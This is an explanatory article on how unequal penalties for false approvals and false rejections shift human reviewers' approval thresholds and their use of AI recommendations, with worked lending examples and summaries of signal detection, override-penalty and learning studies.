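# How asymmetric error penalties shape human reviewers' risk-taking with AI advice

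## What false approvals and false rejections cost a reviewer

Many organisations that screen cases with an AI system leave the final decision to a person. A bank's loan reviewer, for example, reads an application, sees the AI's recommendation, and then approves or rejects the loan. She makes a false approval if she approves a loan that then defaults, and a false rejection if she turns away someone who would have repaid. The two mistakes seldom have equal consequences for her. A default is recorded with its date, the amount and her name, whereas usually nobody finds out that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how this difference changes the risks a reviewer takes and how she uses the AI's advice.

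To say anything exact about her incentives, one has to write down what she gets for each combination of decision and outcome. That table is the payoff matrix. Suppose the bank credits her with 1 for every loan that the borrower repays, charges her 4 for every default, and gives her nothing for a rejection:

| | Borrower would repay | Borrower would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +1 | −4 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

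The cost of an error is the difference between the payoff from the right decision and the payoff from the wrong one. Here a false approval costs the reviewer 4, and a false rejection costs her 1 even though she pays nothing. The cost ratio, the cost of a false approval divided by the cost of a false rejection, is therefore 4. Because only these differences matter, a reward can have the same effect as a fine. If an experimenter who knows how every loan would turn out pays her 2 for each bad loan she rejects, the cost of a false approval rises from 4 to 6 with no new penalty.

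A ratio of 4 is not extreme for lending. The German credit data in the UCI Machine Learning Repository come with a cost matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to classifying a bad customer as good and 1 to classifying a good customer as bad.

### The approval threshold

Let p be the probability, as the reviewer sees it after reading the file and the AI recommendation, that the case is bad. Write c_FA for the cost of a false approval and c_FR for the cost of a false rejection. If she approves, she expects to lose p × c_FA. If she rejects, she expects to lose (1 − p) × c_FR. Approval is the better choice, or at least no worse, as long as

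p × c_FA ≤ (1 − p) × c_FR

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≤ c_FR / (c_FR + c_FA).

The right-hand side is her approval threshold, the highest probability of a bad case at which she still approves. Dividing through by c_FR turns it into 1 / (1 + cost ratio). Equal costs give a threshold of 50%. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Out of five loans at that risk, four earn 1 each and the fifth loses 4, so she breaks even. The German credit costs give about 17%. Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold by 30 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 9 lowers it by only 10 more. A ratio below 1, as at a lender that considers a lost customer worse than a default, raises the threshold above 50%.

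*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule, long known in machine learning, to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the same expression for a judge who must release or jail a defendant. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to whether a deceased donor's kidney should stay in the usual allocation sequence. Wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence costs 1, wrongly moving it out costs β, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + β). With β at 0.5, the value behind the paper's main results, a kidney stays in sequence only if the chance that it belongs there is at least two thirds. The chance that it does not belong there can therefore be at most one third, which is the limit the loan formula gives for a bad case when the cost ratio is 2.

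"False positive" can mean opposite errors in these papers. In the kidney paper, it means an organ that wrongly stays in sequence, the counterpart of a false approval. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), which uses bank-account fraud as its example, it means a legitimate application that the bank rejects, which is a false rejection.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that economists use it for variability in a choice's payoff, while signal detection researchers use it for the likelihood of incurring a cost. Risk-taking here means willingness to approve at a given probability that the case is bad. A reviewer who drops her threshold to 20% because defaults cost four times as much as false rejections takes fewer risks in this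 sense, but she need not be risk-averse in the economist's sense, since that threshold maximises her expected payoff.

The formula is also only as accurate as p. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer* cites work by Sheng and Ling from 2006 showing that the link between error penalties and the best threshold does not always hold in practice. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes a workaround for classifiers, which is to ignore the theoretical threshold, try many others on a validation set and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. A reviewer's p is harder to measure because researchers mostly see only her decisions.

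### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory lets us infer something about a reviewer from her decisions alone. She forms an impression of how bad each application looks. Good applications sometimes look bad and bad ones good, so the distributions of her impressions for the two groups overlap. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, describe two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she tells good applications from bad. It is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point on the scale beyond which she calls an application bad. A lower criterion means more rejections and less risk-taking.

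Both come out of a count of four outcomes. Taking a bad loan as the thing to detect, they are:

| | Case is bad | Case is good |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | Hit | False alarm (false rejection) |
| Reviewer approves | Miss (false approval) | Correct rejection |

The bottom-right label, "correct rejection", is easy to misread. It means rejecting the idea that something is wrong, so for a loan it is an approval.

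If a reviewer rejects a share H of bad cases and a share F of good cases, her sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and her criterion is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a standard normal score. She can set c at any value, whatever her d′.

An invented example shows how a penalty affects false approvals and false rejections. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 judges 1,000 applications, 200 of them bad, and sets her criterion where her expected cost is lowest. The example follows the standard model in assuming that the distributions for good and bad applications are normal curves of equal width.

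| | Equal costs | False approval costs 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.69 | 0 |
| False approvals | 76 | 32 |
| False rejections | 36 | 127 |
| All errors | 112 | 159 |

The penalty more than halves her false approvals because she raises her threshold for approving an application. Her ability to tell a good application from a bad one has not changed. If a false approval counts four times as much as a false rejection, her weighted errors total 255, compared with 340 under her old pattern. But she makes more mistakes in total, and her accuracy falls from about 89% to 84%, so anyone who scored her on accuracy alone would conclude that the penalty had made her a worse reviewer.

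The criterion in the right-hand column is zero only because two imbalances in this example cancel out. Bad cases are a quarter as common as good ones, but approving a bad case is penalized four times as heavily as rejecting a good one. Locke and Robinson stress that the best criterion depends on both base rates and payoffs, so a researcher who wants to infer a penalty from a criterion has to know how common bad cases are.

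The interface can also affect a reviewer's decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The task content was the same for everyone. The three groups that saw recommendations had a lower criterion than the unaided group, by 0.19 to 0.34, meaning they called a theme present on less evidence. The group with tools but no recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. The researchers found no significant effect of the interface on sensitivity or accuracy. They describe performance as identical, which is a strong claim to base on a null result with fewer than 60 people per group on average and ten test trials each. The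 shift in criterion is the firmer finding, and it means that a study of penalties needs a comparison group with the same AI and the same interface, because otherwise the interface could account for the shift.

### Three penalty schemes

"Penalising errors" can mean at least three things, and a reviewer should respond differently to each.

With an error-type asymmetry, false approvals and false rejections cost different amounts. Experiments on loan officers' pay work with schemes of this kind. In the tables below, correct decisions pay nothing and errors carry the whole cost:

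| Error-type asymmetry | Borrower would repay | Borrower would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | −4 |
| Reject | −1 | 0 |

This matrix looks different from the one at the start, but it has the same gaps, so the threshold is still 20%. That threshold applies whatever the AI recommended.

A general error penalty charges the same for any wrong answer:

| General error penalty | Borrower would repay | Borrower would default |
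|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | −2 |
| Reject | −2 | 0 |

The threshold is 50%, and it would stay there if each error cost 200. Raising both fines equally gives the reviewer a reason to read more carefully, or to avoid answering if she can, but not to favour approval or rejection.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, ran a loan task in which false approvals and false rejections cost the same. Their 175 participants played loan officers over 20 cases and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, from 1 to 5, before and after seeing an AI forecast of repayment. A rating of 5 won 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if not, while a 4 won or lost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2 won 10 and 5 cents if the borrower defaulted and lost the same amounts if the borrower repaid. A 3 paid nothing either way. If p is the probability of default,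 the expected payoff of a 5 is 10 × (1 − 2p) cents, always double that of a 4, so a participant who cared only about expected money would answer 5 whenever p was below one half and 1 whenever it was above. The middle ratings put less money at stake. People who use them may be cautious about money or may just not care about five cents, and neither tells us how they weigh one error against the other.

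When false approvals already cost a reviewer more than false rejections, adding the same penalty to both gives the reviewer a reason to approve riskier loans. Suppose a false approval costs 4 and a false rejection costs 1, and management then adds a fine of 5 for any mistake. The costs become 9 and 6, and the risk of default above which the reviewer should reject a loan rises from 20% to 40%.

An override penalty depends on the AI. The reviewer bears an extra cost when she errs against its recommendation, for instance because an overruled recommendation triggers an audit. With a basic cost of 1 for either error and 2 more for an error made against the advice:

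| Override penalty | AI recommends approval: would repay | AI recommends approval: would default | AI recommends rejection: would repay | AI recommends rejection: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reject | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Under McLaughlin and Spiess's model, she now has two thresholds, 75% when the AI recommends approval and 25% when it recommends rejection.

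One application is enough to separate the schemes. Say the reviewer has read everything, the recommendation included, and puts the chance of default at 30%. Under the asymmetric scheme she rejects. Under the general penalty she approves. Under the override penalty she approves if the AI recommended approval and rejects if it recommended rejection, although her opinion of the applicant is the same in both cases. (The recommendation may also have changed that opinion, since it carries information, but this happens under any scheme.)

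Researchers who record only how often people agree with the AI will struggle to distinguish the effect of penalizing false approvals from that of penalizing overrides. If the AI mostly recommends rejection, a heavy penalty on false approvals raises agreement, much as an override penalty would. To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to count agreement with "approve" and "reject" recommendations separately.

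### Fewer risks without less trust

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 30% chance of default and recommends approval because its designers set the cutoff at 50%. The reviewer's penalty is 4 for a false approval and 1 for a false rejection. Her expected penalty is therefore 1.2 if she approves and 0.7 if she rejects, so she overrules the AI even though she fully trusts its estimate. Seven in ten such applicants would have repaid, and a study that measures reliance against accuracy will count those rejections as under-reliance.

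*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own judgement. Reliance is appropriate when it matches the level that maximises expected payoff. If a false approval is penalised four times as heavily as a false rejection, that level changes accordingly, and the rejection above no longer counts as a failure. Measuring reliance this way requires someone to record the reviewer's own judgement before she sees the recommendation, which few workplaces do.

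A reviewer who distrusts the AI should override both "approve" and "reject" recommendations more often, while one who fears false approvals should override "approve" more often and "reject" less often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection to the advice instead of the case, so its criterion measures a general tendency to accept or refuse the AI's recommendations, good or bad. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, people whose first judgement conflicted with the AI's switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own judgement 80% of the time when it was wrong. They were wary of advice, but this doesn't establish whether they were also strict about cases.

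Asking people how much they trust the system does not settle the question either. In Nizri and colleagues' loan task, average trust ratings did not differ significantly between four versions of the forecast, and only a fifth version, with random outcomes, scored lower. Yet approval ratings followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers calibrated the probabilities and then adjusted them for the way people misread probabilities. The researchers suggest that people may trust these forecasts more than they report. That is debatable because the adjustment pushes forecasts towards 0 and 100%, and a more extreme forecast is a stronger reason to act at any level of trust.

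## Theory: how a reviewer should respond, and why real reviewers may not

A reviewer should decide by comparing her estimated probability of default with the approval threshold. An AI recommendation changes that estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

Suppose the AI recommends rejection for 80% of the applicants who would default and for 20% of those who would repay. A reviewer reads a file and, before she looks at the recommendation, puts the chance of default at 60%. Out of 1,000 applicants like this one, 600 would default and 400 would repay, and the AI sorts them as follows:

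| | Would default | Would repay | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| AI recommends rejection | 480 | 80 | 86% |

If the two errors cost the same, she should follow both recommendations. If the cost ratio is 4, the threshold is 20%, so she should override the "approve" recommendation and turn down the applicant with a 27% risk.

The same calculation works for any starting estimate. A "reject" recommendation from this AI multiplies the odds of default by 4 (80% divided by 20%), and an "approve" recommendation divides them by 4. That gives three ranges:

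| What she should do | Her own estimate, equal costs | Her own estimate, cost ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve whatever the AI recommends | Below 20% | Below 6% |
| Follow the AI | 20% to 80% | 6% to 50% |
| Reject whatever the AI recommends | Above 80% | Above 50% |

The higher cost ratio makes her override "approve" for applicants she puts between 50% and 80%, and stops her from overriding "reject" for those between 6% and 20%.

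A study that measured reliance by accuracy would count 320 of her 440 overrides of "approve" as under-reliance, because those applicants would have repaid. It would count the other 120 as good judgement, although she made all 440 for the same reason and on the same information. Yet overriding all 440 gave a total penalty of 320, compared with 120 × 4 = 480 if she had followed the AI.

Dividing the odds by 4 is right only if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she and the AI both rely on the applicant's credit score, the recommendation partly repeats evidence she has already counted. In the extreme case, it adds nothing and she should stay at 60%. A reviewer who barely reacts to advice may therefore be stubborn, or may be right to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

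### When an error against the AI costs extra

McLaughlin and Spiess study override penalties in a principal–agent model, meaning that one party sets the terms under which another decides. The principal, here the bank, chooses when the AI recommends approval and when it recommends rejection. The agent, here the reviewer, sees the recommendation along with information that the AI lacks, and makes the decision. The bank loses c_FA from a false approval and c_FR from a false rejection, whatever the AI recommended. The reviewer bears the same losses plus an extra one, Δ, if she overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong:

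| Reviewer's loss | AI recommends approval: would repay | AI recommends approval: would default | AI recommends rejection: would repay | AI recommends rejection: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | c_FA | 0 | c_FA + Δ_FA |
| Reject | c_FR + Δ_FR | 0 | c_FR | 0 |

She therefore has two thresholds:

- after "approve": (c_FR + Δ_FR) / (c_FR + c_FA + Δ_FR)
- after "reject": c_FR / (c_FR + c_FA + Δ_FA)

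Suppose a false rejection costs 1, a false approval costs 4, and the reviewer bears an extra cost of 5 if she approves a bad loan that the AI recommended rejecting. After a "reject" recommendation, the highest probability of a bad loan at which she will approve falls from 20% to 10%. After "approve", it stays at 20%. The bank loses out when the AI recommends rejecting an applicant and the reviewer, taking that recommendation into account, puts the probability between 10% and 20%. At 15%, approving costs the bank 0.60 on average and rejecting costs it 0.85, but the reviewer rejects because approving would cost her 1.35.

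An extra penalty of 5 has a much larger effect on the opposite override. If she also faces it for rejecting a good applicant against an "approve" recommendation, her threshold after "approve" rises from 20% to 60%. The effect is larger because a false rejection originally carried the smaller penalty, which the extra 5 raises from 1 to 6.

McLaughlin and Spiess call the result over-adherence. As the extra losses grow, the reviewer follows the AI more often, and in the limit she overrides it only when she is certain. The bank wanted a human reviewer partly because she knows things the AI doesn't, but the extra losses give her a reason not to act on that knowledge. In their model, the bank's expected loss never falls when the extra losses rise.

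The bank can even be worse off than with no AI at all. Suppose the reviewer sees 1,000 applicants who each appear to have a 15% risk of default, and a weak AI recommends rejecting 60% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones. The risk is about 17% after a "reject" recommendation and 12% after "approve", so the bank would want her to approve everyone. Without the AI she does, and the 150 defaults cost the bank 600. With the AI and the extra penalty, she rejects all 515 applicants the AI recommends rejecting. This prevents 90 defaults but turns away 425 good customers, and the bank's loss rises to 665. Here the bank could avoid the added loss by having the AI always recommend approval, since overriding an "approve" recommendation carries no surcharge. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every recommendation policy does worse than giving no advice, but this requires a surcharge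 on both kinds of override.

The paper points to audits, malpractice suits and the difficulty of explaining a bad hire whom an algorithm had advised against as reasons for such an extra penalty. It also argues that institutions will usually punish the two kinds of override unequally. A manager who rejects a good candidate against advice is unlikely to be blamed, because nobody sees how the candidate would have performed.

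Some organisations make every override costly, right or wrong, for instance by requiring a written justification. In an extension that covers this case, a cost of 0.5 per override would give our reviewer thresholds of 30% after "approve" and 10% after "reject". If an override costs her more than 1, she follows a "reject" recommendation even when she knows the borrower will repay.

All of this assumes that the reviewer and the bank agree on the basic costs. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if they disagree, an override penalty can help. Suppose the reviewer treats a default as nine times as bad as a lost customer, so she rejects applicants whose default risk is above 10%, while the bank wants a threshold of 20%. If wrongly rejecting an applicant against an "approve" recommendation carries an extra penalty of 1.25 times the cost of a lost customer, her threshold on those cases rises to 20%.

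### Changing the recommendations

The paper's main remedy is to give the recommendation that reviewers are afraid to override less often. If they are afraid to approve applicants the AI says to reject, the AI should slightly raise the level of risk at which it recommends rejection. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this for small extra losses, under conditions on how the AI's information relates to the reviewer's. Another remedy is a neutral "don't know" recommendation, which gives the reviewer nothing to override.

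They illustrate both with a simple example. The reviewer and the AI each see one number between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely, and the loan defaults if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The AI recommends rejection if its own number is above some cutoff. McLaughlin and Spiess leave the costs as symbols. With costs of 1 and 4, the bank's losses per 1,000 applications are:

| | No override penalty | Extra 5 for wrongly approving against "reject" | Extra 5 for either wrong override |
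|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| "Reject" for half of applicants | 200 | 206 | 306 |
| Best single cutoff | 200 | 206 | 278 |
| Best cutoffs with a neutral option | 133 | 136 | 164 |

With a surcharge only on approving against "reject", over-adherence costs the bank about 6, and moving the cutoff recovers almost none of it. Moving the cutoff matters more if both overrides carry the surcharge, because the reviewer then approves loans at up to 60% risk after an "approve" recommendation. The neutral option does well in every column, mostly because three possible messages carry more information than two. It saves 67 even for a reviewer with no override penalty.

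The cutoff in the first column, 0.5, is the best one for a recommendation in this example. An AI deciding alone would instead reject whenever its number exceeded 0.2. The reviewer will apply the cost ratio herself, so the AI helps her most by splitting the applicants evenly.

When a system shows a risk score but no recommendation, a reviewer may still read a high score as advice to reject, and expect blame if she approves. For these systems, McLaughlin and Spiess propose hiding scores near the cutoff. Scores just above and just below it carry nearly the same information, but only the higher ones expose her to extra blame for approving. In their example, the benefit of reducing distortion outweighs the loss of information when the hidden band is narrow, but not when it is too wide.

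These designs work only if the bank knows roughly how large the extra losses are and the reviewer interprets a blank or a neutral message correctly. They also take the override penalty as given. If the bank's own audits create that penalty, the bank could instead audit all defaults alike, whatever the AI recommended. It does not have that option if the penalty comes from the courts or from the reviewer's own feelings about going against advice.

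### Limited attention

A reviewer with forty files to get through can't read them all closely. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) study what happens when a person with limited attention gets help from a machine. They use a rational inattention model, in which a person chooses how much to find out, and removing more uncertainty takes more mental effort. The machine's information is accurate and free but sometimes incomplete. They find that this help always improves overall accuracy but may make some errors more frequent.

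That sounds contradictory until one works through a case. In the model a correct decision is worth 1, and λ is the cost of attention. If g is the chance that an applicant is good, the share of applicants that the reviewer approves is, in the form that Boyacı and colleagues derive from earlier work by Matějka and McKay,

g / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − g) / (e^(1/λ) − 1)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Let λ be about 0.72, which makes e^(1/λ) equal to 4. At that cost of attention, whenever she finds a file worth reading at all, she reads until her decision has an 80% chance of being right.

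Suppose 30% of applicants are good. By the formula she approves 17% of them. Now the bank adds an AI that runs one check, which every good applicant passes. Half of all applicants fail it, and she rejects them without reading further. Among those who pass, 60% are good, and she approves two thirds of them. Per 1,000 applicants:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 33 | 67 |
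| False rejections | 167 | 33 |
| All errors | 200 | 100 |

With the AI's check, the reviewer makes half as many errors overall but twice as many false approvals. Before, most applicants were bad, so she needed strong evidence to approve one. An applicant who has passed the check looks fairly good from the start, so she needs less evidence and approves more of the bad ones.

Whether the bank benefits depends on the cost ratio. At a ratio of 4, errors cost it about 300 in both columns, so it gains nothing from the ten extra points of accuracy apart from any reading time saved. At a higher ratio, it loses. However, the reviewer in this example earns the same for avoiding either error. If her pay reflected the bank's costs, she would approve fewer of the applicants who passed the AI's check. Her trust in the AI is also not misplaced, because its check is never wrong about the applicants who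 fail. An increase in false approvals after an AI is introduced is therefore weak evidence that reviewers have become complacent.

### Learning from approved cases only

The Bayesian calculation at the start assumed that the reviewer knew how accurate the AI was. In practice she has to learn that from experience, and her experience is one-sided because a rejected loan never defaults or gets repaid. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this problem. The supervisor in the model makes a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, without knowing whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She finds out whether the machine was right, and updates her opinion of it, only when she acts, which in lending means approving the loan.

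In one example, 80% of a bank's applicants would repay and the reviewer's threshold is 20%. Judging alone, she would approve 70% of good applicants and 30% of bad ones. The AI is either better than her, approving 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones, or worse, approving 60% and 40%. While she follows it, each repaid loan multiplies her odds that the AI is better by 80/60, and each default multiplies them by 20/40.

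Suppose the AI is the worse one. Out of 1,000 applicants, it recommends approving 480 good ones and 80 bad ones, or six repayments for every default. Six repayments and one default multiply her odds by about 2.8, so the longer she follows the AI, the surer she becomes that it is better than she is. It also turns away 320 good applicants, twice as many as the better AI would, but she never learns that they would have repaid.

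de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the machine is worse and cases that call for action are common enough, her belief eventually settles on one answer, and that answer may be wrong. "Common enough" means above about 62% with the accuracies used here. Much depends on early luck. If the first few approvals go badly she returns to her own judgement, and the cases she approves against the AI's advice then help to show her how poor it is.

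When few cases warrant action, the reviewer fails in a different way. Suppose 30% of patients need a biopsy, the doctor performs one whenever the chance of disease is at least 30%, and the machine is better than she is. (A needless biopsy corresponds to a loan that defaults, since both come from acting on a case that didn't warrant it.) Out of 1,000 patients, the machine recommends 240 biopsies that are needed and 140 that aren't. After 19 biopsies in that ratio, 12 needed and 7 needless, the doctor's odds that the machine is better fall to a quarter of what they were. She stops trusting it and decides for herself, but the biopsies she then performs show her that it was often right where she was wrong, so she starts to trust it again. If fewer than about 38% of patients need the biopsy, this cycle never ends, and she "hesitates forever" (*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*).

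Frequent overriding may therefore have nothing to do with a dislike of algorithms. The paper's press release, ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), makes this point prominently. It also quotes Gurkan as saying that people lack opportunities to learn unless they continually take account of the machine's advice. But the paper proves that a supervisor who never overrides the better machine becomes convinced that it is the worse one if cases that call for action are rare enough. A supervisor who always decides for herself, and checks the machine's recommendation whenever she acts, does learn the truth.

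The result depends on how the reviewer learns as well as on the missing outcomes. In the lending example, 14% of the loans that the worse AI recommends end in default, compared with 6% for the better one, so a reviewer who compared default rates would work out which AI she had. The reviewer in the model updates on each approved loan separately and ignores what she could infer from how often the AI recommends approval. Real reviewers may well do the same, but that psychological claim needs evidence.

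A reviewer's pay also depends on which of her errors are discovered. Suppose a bank charges her 4 for a false approval and 1 for a false rejection, but discovers only one false rejection in ten. She then expects to pay only 0.1 for a false rejection, so the cost ratio rises from 4 to 40 and her threshold drops to about 2%. The bank can avoid this problem by instead crediting her with 1 for every repaid loan, because she then loses that credit whenever she rejects a good applicant, whether or not anyone finds out.

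### Risk aversion, loss aversion and limited liability

The threshold formula assumes that the reviewer cares only about expected money and can be charged the full penalty. The bank in the earlier example credits the reviewer 1 for a repaid loan, charges 4 for a default, and pays nothing for a rejection.

A risk-averse reviewer will take a lower average payoff to avoid a gamble. Rejection is the certain option, so risk aversion lowers her threshold. If she has 10 in other pay at stake and values money logarithmically, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion, her threshold is about 16% instead of 20%. If she has 1,000, it is almost 20%. This kind of risk aversion should therefore hardly matter in an experiment where participants stand to win or lose a few cents.

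The threshold also depends on how the bank writes the contract. If correct decisions pay nothing and the two errors cost 4 and 1, neither decision has a certain payoff, and the same reviewer with 10 at stake has a threshold of about 17%. If the two errors cost the same, risk aversion has no effect under this contract, because both decisions risk the same loss and she should still prefer the one with the smaller chance of it.

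Loss aversion means giving more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size, with both measured from a reference point. If the reviewer compares her pay with the zero she gets for a rejection, and losses weigh twice as much as gains, a default feels like −8. Her threshold is then 1/9, or about 11%. If correct decisions instead pay nothing and both errors carry charges, both charges are losses. Loss aversion then doubles the weight of both, which leaves their ratio at 4 and the threshold at 20%.

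Her reference point could also be what she would have got by following the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion around this reference point is equivalent to an override penalty. The penalty for each error against the AI is the error's basic cost times (the weight on losses minus one), so with a weight of 2 she treats these errors as twice as bad. Her threshold is then 33% after "approve" and 11% after "reject", although nobody audits or blames her for overriding.

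Limited liability has the opposite effect. An employer can withhold a reviewer's bonus or dismiss her, but usually can't collect the full cost of a bad loan from her. If the most she can lose is 2, the nominal charge of 4 is effectively only 2, and her threshold rises from 20% to 33%. It rises further as the amount she can still lose shrinks. A reviewer who has already lost her whole bonus loses nothing more from a default and still earns 1 for a repayment, so she should approve everyone. The same can happen in an experiment that promises participants they will never leave with less than their show-up fee.

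### What experiments can test

For the contract that pays +1, −4 and 0, these mechanisms predict the following approval thresholds:

| What drives the reviewer | After "approve" | After "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money only | 20% | 20% |
| Extra 5 for wrongly approving against "reject" | 20% | 10% |
| Extra 5 for either wrong override | 60% | 10% |
| Risk aversion, with 10 in other pay | 16% | 16% |
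| Loss aversion, compared with the pay for rejecting | 11% | 11% |
| Loss aversion, compared with following the AI | 33% | 11% |
| Losses capped at 2 | 33% | 33% |

When the cost ratio rises, reviewers should override more "approve" recommendations and fewer "reject" ones. Raising two equal penalties together should not change the threshold, but the limited-attention model predicts that it will improve judgement. If a correct decision is worth 2 instead of 1, the reviewer in that example reads until she has a 94% chance of being right, up from 80%.

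If reviewers use different thresholds after the AI recommends "approve" than after it recommends "reject", that suggests an override penalty or loss aversion relative to the AI. If the gap persists when overriding carries no penalty, loss aversion is the more likely explanation. Experimenters can test for the other kind of loss aversion by comparing two contracts with the same cost differences, one that rewards good approvals and one that only charges for errors. To test the learning model, they can show some participants the outcome of every case and others only the outcomes of cases they approved.

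All of these tests need to separate the reviewer's threshold from her probability estimate. If she rejects an applicant whom the AI puts at a 15% risk, her threshold may be 10%, or it may be 20% and she may think the AI underestimates the risk. Her decision is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to ask for her estimate or design a task in which the probability is known.

The theory also doesn't predict the sizes of these effects, because it doesn't specify how much weight a given reviewer puts on losses or how much blame she expects for an override. Some of the mechanisms also have opposite effects and can offset each other. For example, a reviewer who weighs losses double but can lose at most 2 experiences a default as −4. Her threshold is 20%, the same as that of someone who cares only about expected money and pays the full charge.

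## Detection experiments with payoffs and automated alerts

Detection experiments use artificial cases to get a known probability. The experimenter chooses how common bad cases are, how similar good and bad cases look, and the penalty for each error. The experimenter can then calculate the best criterion and measure how far people's criteria are from it.

### Unequal payoffs without a machine

Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, deliberately made the task almost impossible. Students looked at 70 computer-generated people for two seconds each, then had to pick them out from a mix of old and new figures. The figures looked so similar that sensitivity averaged only 0.15, close to guessing.

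In the version with money, each correct answer earned 10 cents. In some blocks of trials, participants lost 20 cents for a miss (failing to recognise a person from the study list) and nothing for a false alarm. In other blocks, they lost 20 cents for a false alarm and nothing for a miss. If we treat a person from the list as the bad case, a miss is a false approval and a false alarm is a false rejection. When misses are fined, a false approval costs 30 cents (the 20-cent fine plus the 10 cents not earned) and a false rejection costs 10. The cost ratio is therefore 3, and the approval threshold is 25%. In the other blocks, the ratio is one third and the threshold is 75%.

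Half of the people in the test were from the list, and a faint sense of familiarity hardly changes those odds. The probability practically never falls below 25% or rises above 75%, so the best policy is to give the same answer every time. Participants didn't do this. The ranges below cover the separate groups that did the task for money:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion when misses were fined | −0.53 to −0.58 | −0.87 to −0.95 |
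| Criterion when false alarms were fined | 0.43 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| Average shift between the two | 0.95 to 1.00 | 1.61 to 1.92 |
| Misses when these were fined | 28–29% | 19–20% |
| False alarms when these were fined | 32–33% | 19–24% |

The criterion moved in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. When misses are fined, someone who guesses and calls 70% of the people old earns an average of 2 cents per answer, compared with 5 cents for calling everyone old.

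Other participants did the task without money, as guards on a security patrol who had to avoid either letting dangerous people go or harming innocent ones. Without feedback, money moved the criterion no further than this story did. With feedback, money moved it further, by 1.61 compared with 0.99 for the story in the group that did both tasks.

Kantner and colleagues think that people keep consulting their impressions even when those impressions are worthless. To test this, they told 91 students that an equipment failure had prevented them from seeing the list of suspects, and that people's appearance would not help. Sixteen students then had the lowest rate the scoring allowed for at least one of the errors they had been told to avoid, compared with two on an ordinary patrol. But average rates of these errors were still at least 24% for false alarms and 32% for misses. Many students later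 said they had gone by appearance because they had "nothing else to go on".

The less a person can tell from a case, the further she has to move her criterion when penalties are unequal, so these results don't show that people always respond too little. With these payoffs, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 would need to move it by only 1.1 between the two schemes, about as far as these students moved it without feedback. The finding applies best to a reviewer with little information, such as one who has two minutes to read a short file. The ratio of the penalties should decide most of her cases, but these results suggest she won't let it. People also differed widely. Of the 468 tests in the experiment with money, 46 showed almost no shift and 22 showed close to the largest possible one.

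### Compliance and reliance

An alert adds a second source of evidence. Users can respond to it in two ways, which the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished in 2001. Compliance means acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance means holding back when it doesn't. For a loan reviewer, compliance is following a "reject" recommendation and reliance is following an "approve" recommendation. ("Reliance" is narrower here than in studies that use the word for following any AI advice.)

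How far a loan reviewer should comply with an AI's "reject" recommendations and rely on its "approve" recommendations depends on how often each is right. False alarms make "reject" right less often, and misses do the same for "approve". If the AI raises many false alarms but rarely misses a bad loan, the reviewer should comply little with "reject" and rely heavily on "approve".

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested whether people judge a system's alarms and its silence separately. They varied whether the system tended towards false alarms or misses, and how risky the situation seemed, and recorded how often people looked for more information before acting. With a system prone to misses, people re-checked often only when no alarm had sounded, which is sensible. With a system prone to false alarms, people in the high-risk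 condition re-checked more often after both alarms and silence, although silence from such a system is good evidence that nothing is wrong.

Higher risk led to more re-checking with every system, and the increase was larger with systems prone to false alarms. A dangerous situation can make both errors more serious, so risk in this experiment is not a cost ratio. Still, the experiment shows that re-checking is another possible response to a penalty. A reviewer who fears a false approval may ask for another payslip before she rejects anyone, which a researcher who counts only approvals and rejections would miss.

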